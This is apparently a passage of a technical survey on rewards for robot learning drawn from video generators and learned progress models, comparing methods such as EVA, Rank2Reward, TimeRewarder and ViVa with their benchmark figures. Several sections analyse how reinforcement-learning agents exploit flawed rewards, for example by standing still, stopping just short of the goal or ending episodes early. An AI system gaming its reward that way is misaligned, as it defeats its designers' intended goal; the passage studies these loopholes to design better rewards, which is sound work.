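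How often a video is usable depends heavily on the generator. Mao and colleagues generated ten videos per task and counted those from which they could reliably recover the object's path. The share was 70% for Veo 3, 36% for Tesseract (a model fine-tuned on robot data), 4% for CogVideoX1.5-5B and 2% for Cosmos-2B. PhysWorld's success rate of 82% is higher than Veo 3's 70%, so the robot presumably tried to follow only the usable videos. These generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

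A video can also look flawless but show the wrong thing. Mei and colleagues list poor instruction following among the main problems of video models, especially in long videos. Patel and colleagues measured instruction following by having a vision-language model judge from four frames of each video whether the task had happened. The table shows how many of the ten videos per task passed and how often RIGVid's robot then succeeded.

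| | Pouring water | Lifting a lid | Placing a spatula | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora videos that passed (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kling 1.5 videos that passed (%) | 52.6 | 27.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Kling 1.6 videos that passed (%) | 83 | 66 | 55 | 45 |
| Robot success, unfiltered Kling 1.6 (%) | 80 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| Robot success, filtered Kling 1.6 (%) | 100 | 80 | 90 | 70 |

Sora's videos looked impressive but moved the camera or swapped objects. With Kling 1.6, multiplying the pass rate by the filtered success rate gives 83%, 53%, 50% and 32%. These are close to the unfiltered rates, as expected if the robot almost never succeeds from a bad video.

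With filtered generated videos, the robot did about as well as with videos of real people. Six of the 40 attempts failed, one because the object slipped and five because of depth errors. Depth errors also occurred with real footage, so better video generators wouldn't fix them.

A video doesn't show how hard the fingers press, and the hand often hides the point where it touches a small object. Dream2Flow chooses the grasp closest to the thumb in the video, which works only if the thumb is visible and the program locates it correctly. PhysWorld also fills in missing information by guessing mass and friction, but the video can't confirm those guesses.

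### Benchmarks of generated robot video

*Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RBench, a benchmark for videos in which a robot does the task. Its 650 pairs of a picture and an instruction cover single-arm, dual-arm, humanoid and four-legged robots. Vision-language models answer a checklist about each video, looking for objects that float or pass through each other, objects that move with a gripper that isn't touching them, robots with extra arms or changing limb lengths, and missing or out-of-order steps.

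A video in which almost nothing happens can look smooth and physically correct, much like the problem with the stationary policy. One score therefore measures how far the robot moves, after correcting for camera motion.

Deng and colleagues tested 25 video generation models and found significant deficiencies in their ability to generate physically realistic robot behaviour. Scores on the RBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.96 with human ratings, so the benchmark is useful for choosing a generator, but its score for the particular video a robot follows may still be wrong.

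### Filtering, and a reward for the video model

The simplest repair is to filter out bad videos, as RIGVid does. Its filter agreed with human judgement much better than two standard video-quality scores did, with an average correlation of 0.84 against 0.34 and 0.37, and most of its errors were good videos that it rejected. RIGVid generates up to five videos and uses the last one if none passes. At a pass rate of 45%, as for sweeping with Kling 1.6, all five fail about 5% of the time. At Kling 1.5's pass rate of 2%, all five would fail about 90% of the time. Filtering therefore works only with a fairly good generator, and each new video takes time. Dream2Flow takes between 3 and 11 minutes to produce one set of point paths, and most of that time is spent generating the video.

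The alternative is to train the generator to make fewer bad videos. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards*, do this with EVA. Here the video model is the learner, and the reward measures whether a robot could carry out the motion it generates:

1. An inverse dynamics model learns from robot demonstrations to read joint positions off video frames, and then stays frozen.
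2. The video model generates several videos for the same instruction.
3. The inverse dynamics model turns each video into a series of joint positions.
4. The program subtracts penalties for acceleration, for jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and for exceeding the robot's speed and acceleration limits.
5. Training makes videos with above-average rewards more likely, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

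Suppose a joint should move through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 degrees, one value per step, so its acceleration is zero. If a distorted frame changes the third value from 2 to 4, the accelerations become +2, −4 and +2, and the jerks become −6 and +6, so one bad frame adds several penalties.

The model started from Wan2.1 and had already been trained on robot videos. People rated 210 generated videos before and after EVA's training, and robots then carried out the generated motions on 21 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulated test suite.

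| | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arm looks intact and moves continuously | 70.5 | 91.4 |
| Contact and object motion look plausible | 83.3 | 86.2 |
| Follows the instruction | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Meets all criteria and completes the task | 68.1 | 83.8 |
| Simulated robot succeeds | 45.8 | 52.3 |

The improvement is largest where the reward applies directly. After the training, 83.8% of the videos met all the criteria, but the simulated robot succeeded in only 52.3% of its attempts, so a video that looks right often doesn't lead to success. On LIBERO, another simulated suite, success rose by 6.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a separate robot policy on the generated videos and their decoded actions. It succeeded 63.7% of the time on three tasks, compared with 54.3% when the training data came from the original model.

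EVA's reward, like a likelihood reward, can be high for a frozen scene. A robot that doesn't move has no acceleration and breaks no speed limit, so a still video gets a reward of zero, the highest possible. The KL penalty counteracts this by keeping the model close to its original videos, in which robots move. The rating for following instructions fell by only one point, or two videos out of 210, so the model didn't collapse into generating still videos.

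## How these rewards differ from learned progress rewards

A progress reward is a learned score of how far a task has advanced towards completion. Like the rewards from video models, it usually comes from action-free videos of a task done well. A video model learns to predict the next frame, whereas a progress model learns how far into the task a frame occurs. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that estimating progress is harder than detecting success because the model must work out which parts of the task are complete and how much remains.

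### Training on the order of frames

Most of these methods assume that a good demonstration moves steadily towards its goal, so a later frame shows more progress than an earlier one. They take their training labels from the order of the frames.

Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, train a network to give each frame a score u. They take two frames, i and j, from the same expert video and maximize the probability of the correct order, where

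p(frame i is later than frame j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

and σ is the function that DRAIL also uses to turn a number into a probability. With scores of 2 and 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If frame i really is the later one, training pushes the two scores further apart. Yang and colleagues set the score of the starting frame to 0, so p = σ(u) is the probability that a frame comes after the start. The progress part of the reward is ln p. The ranking needs expert videos of one task, but no actions, instructions or human labels.

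Another approach treats progress as a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state. If the reward is −1 at every step until the goal, an expert ten steps away has a value of −10, so the value measures the remaining time. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to justify training a network to predict the time between two frames as a fraction of the video's length. In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is +0.3, and the distance back is −0.3. The reward for a step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the new one. VIP, the reward that gave some credit for a missed microwave handle, also learns a value function, but it needs a picture of the goal.

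A vision-language model can learn to estimate progress on many tasks at once. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Qwen3-VL, which has about 8 billion parameters, on 24 datasets of real robots, human hands and simulated robots. They take 11 evenly spaced frames from the start to the finish of each episode and pair each frame with its position in time and a written description of the task. They train three separate models on this data. The progress model gives a frame a score from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, the completion model predicts whether the task is finished, and the contrastive model picks which of two frames is closer to the goal.

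The progress model's average error on held-out frames fell from 0.378 to 0.302 after fine-tuning. This is still large, since always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 scores. The model was better at ranking frames. In attempts by a robot policy that had not yet been refined, its scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with the simulator's own signal.

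### Looking like the demonstrations or being nearer the end

The first and last seconds of a demonstration are equally typical of it, so a likelihood reward can be the same for both, whereas a progress reward should be near 0 at the start and near 1 at the end. An unusual shortcut that works should earn a high progress reward, but a likelihood reward would penalize it.

Failed attempts also affect the two families differently. Adding failures to the training videos of a likelihood model makes failures more likely under the model, which raises their reward. A progress model can learn from failures if something marks them as failures:

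| Method | Training data | Labels | Role of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Expert videos | None, or a task label | None |
| Rank2Reward | Expert videos and the agent's frames | Order of frames | The agent's frames train a classifier |
| TimeRewarder | Expert videos | Time between frames | Reversed frame pairs stand in for failures |
| Large Reward Models | Successful or demonstrative episodes from 24 datasets | Time and an instruction | None in training |
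| ViVa | Demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | Time and success or failure | Part of the training data |

When Liu and colleagues trained TimeRewarder only on forward pairs, without the reversed ones, performance dropped sharply on two tasks with frequent failed grasps, because the model scored failures as partial success.

In both families, a model trained on one task doesn't need a separate goal, because every video ends in the same way. A progress model for many tasks does need one, since lifting a cup off a table is progress towards clearing the table but not towards setting it. Large Reward Models use an instruction to specify the goal. Yang and colleagues used the last frame of each clip as the goal when they trained Rank2Reward on 20,000 clips from Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos. In four randomly chosen held-out clips, the reward rose over time with the correct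 goal image but not with one from another clip.

Outside the training data, a likelihood model usually gives a low reward, apart from exceptions such as very simple images. A ranking network has no such tendency, because its training never includes an unfamiliar frame. In a two-dimensional maze, Yang and colleagues found high progress scores in areas that the expert had never visited. They therefore train a classifier D to tell expert frames from the agent's, as GAIL does, and use

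reward = ln p + α × [ln D − ln(1 − D)]

With α = 1, a frame with p = 0.9 that looks unlike the demonstrations (D = 0.1) gets a reward of −0.11 − 2.20 = −2.30. A frame with p = 0.4 and D = 0.5 gets −0.92, which is higher even though the frame shows less progress, because it looks more like the demonstrations. Rank2Reward thus accounts for both progress and similarity to the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues report that the classifier is sensitive to changes in the background, a weakness of discriminators.

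On eight Meta-World tasks, Rank2Reward clearly beat the baselines on four, matched the best one on two and did worse than it on two. On a real robot arm, it learned all six tasks, each in under two hours. GAIL, which uses the classifier but not the ranking, failed on three and left 60% of the objects on the table in a sweeping task.

### One hundred idle steps

Progress rewards can also remove the incentive to stand still, but only if the agent is rewarded for the change in progress. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and a video model gives an idle agent a standardized likelihood reward of +0.2 per step. With Huang and colleagues' standardization, an agent that moves like the experts earns about 0 per step. The table shows the undiscounted total reward for three hypothetical agents.

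| Agent | Standardized likelihood | Change in progress | Level of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 100 steps | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Advances steadily and finishes at step 100 | 0 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Reaches 0.9 at step 50 and stays there | 10 | 0.9 | 68 |

The likelihood reward is highest for the idle agent. Rewarding the change in progress ranks the agents correctly. Rewarding the level of progress at every step removes the benefit of standing still at the start, but it gives the highest total reward to the agent that stops just short of the goal. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves the same result for visual agents and finds that the advantage of holding partial progress grows in proportion to episode length.

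Large Reward Models uses the model's current progress score as the reward, rather than the change in that score. The program queries the model every ten steps and repeats the score until the next query. This may do little harm when training starts from a policy that already succeeds about half the time, as in these experiments. But an agent that has learned to stop at 0.9 would have little reason to continue, because it would keep receiving a high reward. TeViR's progress term also rewards the current level of progress.

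Taking differences can also fix a reward of the other kind, as in DiTaR, which gives no reward for a permanently frozen scene. *Dejavu* (2025) describes a similar problem with rewarding an agent for resembling a frame from past experience: the agent can find a similar pose and keep "vibrating in place". It instead rewards the agent for moving towards the frame, without penalising it for moving away. This can create a new loophole, because an agent that moves away and comes back may collect the same reward again.

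### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping is the name for the safe way of adding hints to a true reward, γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). Here Φ can be a progress score. Over an episode of T steps, the terms in between cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential Φ is 0 once the episode has ended, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that the best policy therefore stays the same. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses this method for robots. It adds γ × (new progress) − (old progress) to the environment's reward and sets the potential to 0 at the end of the episode.

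ViStep-RL shows that a progress reward must be a difference if the total reward around every loop is zero. Let F(a, b) be the reward for going from progress a to progress b. Going from 0 to a and back gives F(a, 0) = −F(0, a). Going from 0 to a to b and back to 0 then gives F(a, b) = F(0, b) − F(0, a). This version of the proof assumes no discounting.

Strict shaping teaches the agent nothing without a true reward, because every policy gets the same total. In the example above, finishing earns a reward of 1 only because Φ stays at 1 at the end instead of dropping to 0. This makes progress the goal itself, so an error in the progress model can change which policy is best. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks with an automatic check at the end, deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping doesn't change the best policy, so that partial progress counts. It guarantees only that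 any attempt that passes the check scores higher than any that fails.

Discounting also matters if the reward is Φ(new) − Φ(old), without the γ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) argues that this encourages an agent to reach a state with high progress quickly and stay there. That argument is too strong for an agent that can easily finish, since staying at 0.9 gives no reward and the last step gives another 0.1. But the agent can still choose the wrong route. Suppose one route gains 0.9 after 10 steps and then gets stuck, while another gains 1 after 40 steps. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.81 and the second 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the agent prefers the route that gets stuck. Shaping that includes the γ, combined with a success reward, would favour the second route.

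#### Rewards that are negative at every step

Suppose a log-likelihood reward is −0.8 per step and an episode ends when the robot finishes the task or the object falls off the table. Finishing in 50 steps gives a total reward of −40, while pushing the object off after 5 steps gives −4, so the agent learns to push it off. If the reward is instead the change in progress, the total is 1 for finishing and, if the progress model recognizes the failure, about 0 for pushing the object off.

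The reward of −1 per step behind TimeRewarder is also negative, but it works because the penalties stop only when the agent reaches the goal. Progress rewards can also favor ending an episode early. Rank2Reward's ln p is −0.69 at the start and still −0.11 at p = 0.9, although its classifier term can offset this. The problem doesn't arise when all episodes have the same length, because every attempt then collects the same number of rewards.

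### Where progress rewards fail

Progress models can overrate frames that merely look like the end of a task. Liu and colleagues compared a successful and a failed attempt at opening a window. In the failed one, the robot made the opening movement in the air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward gave it misleadingly high scores, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made meaningful contact. Liu and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate their method. A much larger model also has difficulty detecting completion. Wu and colleagues' completion model was right 69.4% of the time after fine-tuning and 69.2% before.

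Time is also an imperfect measure of progress. If a demonstrator pauses for a fifth of the video, the labels rise by 0.2 while the scene stays the same. The model is then trained to give different scores to identical images.

This conflict is worse for tasks without a clear end, such as walking. The same stride occurs 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a video, so a model that sees one frame can only learn to predict the average progress, about 0.5, unless the background shows how far the walker has gone. The predicted change in progress is then close to 0 whatever the agent does. A likelihood reward doesn't have this problem because it rewards each stride for looking like the demonstrated ones. The robot experiments with Rank2Reward, TimeRewarder, Large Reward Models and ViVa all involve moving or handling objects, whereas the VIPER experiments also include controlling simulated bodies.

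Repeated steps cause a similar problem in a task that has an end. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a hand reaches to open a drawer and later withdraws through the same position after putting an object inside. The first visit is 4 steps from the goal and the second is 1 step away, so a model that takes single frames as input learns to predict the average, 2.5. The table shows how this affects a reward based on the change in distance.

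| Step of the correct sequence | True distance | Learned distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | |
| Hand reaches the drawer | 4 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Next step | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Next step | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Hand withdraws | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |

The agent takes five correct steps but gets a penalty for two of them. The rewards still add up to 5, so the penalties may not change the best policy, but they can discourage those steps before the agent finds the whole sequence. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model several past frames, which would let it tell the two visits apart if the frames went back far enough.

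### ViVa: a video generator that predicts progress

The two families can also share a model. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, start from Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator, and train it to estimate progress:

1. The model receives images from three cameras and the robot's current body state, such as its joint positions, in the compressed format that the generator uses for video frames.
2. It receives two further frames of pure noise. One stands for the robot's body state 50 steps later and the other for the progress value.
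3. The model removes the noise from both frames in a single step.
4. The program averages all the numbers in the second frame to get one value.

For an episode of T steps, the training target at step t is the fraction of steps remaining, (T − t)/T, plus 1 if the attempt failed. Halfway through, the target is 0.5 for a success and 1.5 for a failure. The target as printed falls during the episode, but in the paper's tests a rising value means progress, so the published values presumably have the opposite sign.

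Lv and colleagues use ViVa's value estimates to judge past actions rather than as a reward for each step. They rely on RECAP, an existing method for improving robot policies, which uses the value to estimate whether each action turned out better than expected and trains the policy with that information. They compared ViVa with a value model based on a vision-language model, using RECAP and the same robot policy for both, on folding a shirt, packing a box and tidying a paper roll.

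| | Value model | Shirt | Box | Paper roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with progress | Vision-language | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| | ViVa | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Milestones detected (%) | Vision-language | 40.7 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| | ViVa | 99.0 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| Errors detected (%) | Vision-language | 50.0 | 50.6 | 66.7 |
| | ViVa | 100 | 61.2 | 77.8 |
| Robot success (%) | Vision-language | 70 | 60 | 60 |
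| | ViVa | 90 | 70 | 80 |

A detection means that the average value moved in the right direction after an event, so random values would be right about half the time. ViVa's 61.2% on the box task is not far above that. Every error detection rate reported for the shirt task is 0, 50% or 100%, which suggests that the test included very few errors. The robot's average success rate rose from 63.3% to 80%, compared with 40% for the starting policy trained by imitation. All the success rates for single tasks are multiples of ten, so each may come from only ten attempts.

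Without the weights pretrained on video, milestone detection on the box task fell from 73.3% to 52.3% and error detection from 61.2% to 52.4%. However, having the model also generate future images made its values less accurate. Lv and colleagues suggest that generating images, a much harder task, interferes with learning to predict a single number. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the network learned about movement, not from generating video during the robot's task.

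ViVa needs every episode labeled as a success or failure. For each task, Lv and colleagues collected 200 attempts in the first round and 150 in the second, including 50 failures in each round. A likelihood model would have had to discard those failures or treat them as good examples.

### Results on the same tasks

TimeRewarder's experiments compare its progress reward with discriminators and other methods that match the agent's behaviour to expert videos. With 100 expert videos per task and a success signal for every method, TimeRewarder had the highest success rate on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. It also beat the hand-written dense reward on nine of the ten. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hand-written reward often gives too little guidance before the robot touches the object. The experiments did not include VIPER or Diffusion Reward.

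*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* tests both kinds of reward. It includes ReWiND, a progress model that takes a written instruction and trains on expert videos and altered copies of them. The table compares ReWiND with the better of VIPER and Diffusion Reward on each set of tasks. In simulation, all agents also received the sparse reward and an exploration bonus.

| Success (%) | 12 Meta-World tasks | 4 ManiSkill tasks | Real robot, offline |
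|---|---|---|---|
| No learned reward | 56.8 | 74.6 | |
| Better of VIPER and Diffusion Reward | 39.9 | 40.9 | 26.7 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 | 43.3 |

ReWiND did better than the two video-model rewards on all three sets, but on ManiSkill it did worse than having no learned reward. Despite its higher average on Meta-World, its results there were uneven. It finished with a success rate of at least 80% on four of the 12 tasks, the same number as VIPER, while the agent without a learned reward did so on six.

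Neither family was clearly more robust to changes in the picture. Moving the camera changed ReWiND's reward for Meta-World expert videos by 59.5%, compared with 44.6% for VIPER and 42.8% for Diffusion Reward. Strong lighting changes altered ReWiND's reward by 30.1%, less than either of the other two. Shuffling nearby frames barely changed ReWiND's reward (+0.1%), unlike VIPER's, but swapping whole chunks lowered it by 15.9%. On real robot videos, swapping chunks raised it by 19.1%.

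The experimenters weighted the learned reward and the exploration bonus the same way for every method. This keeps the comparison simple, but one pair of weights is unlikely to suit rewards as different as a likelihood and a progress score.
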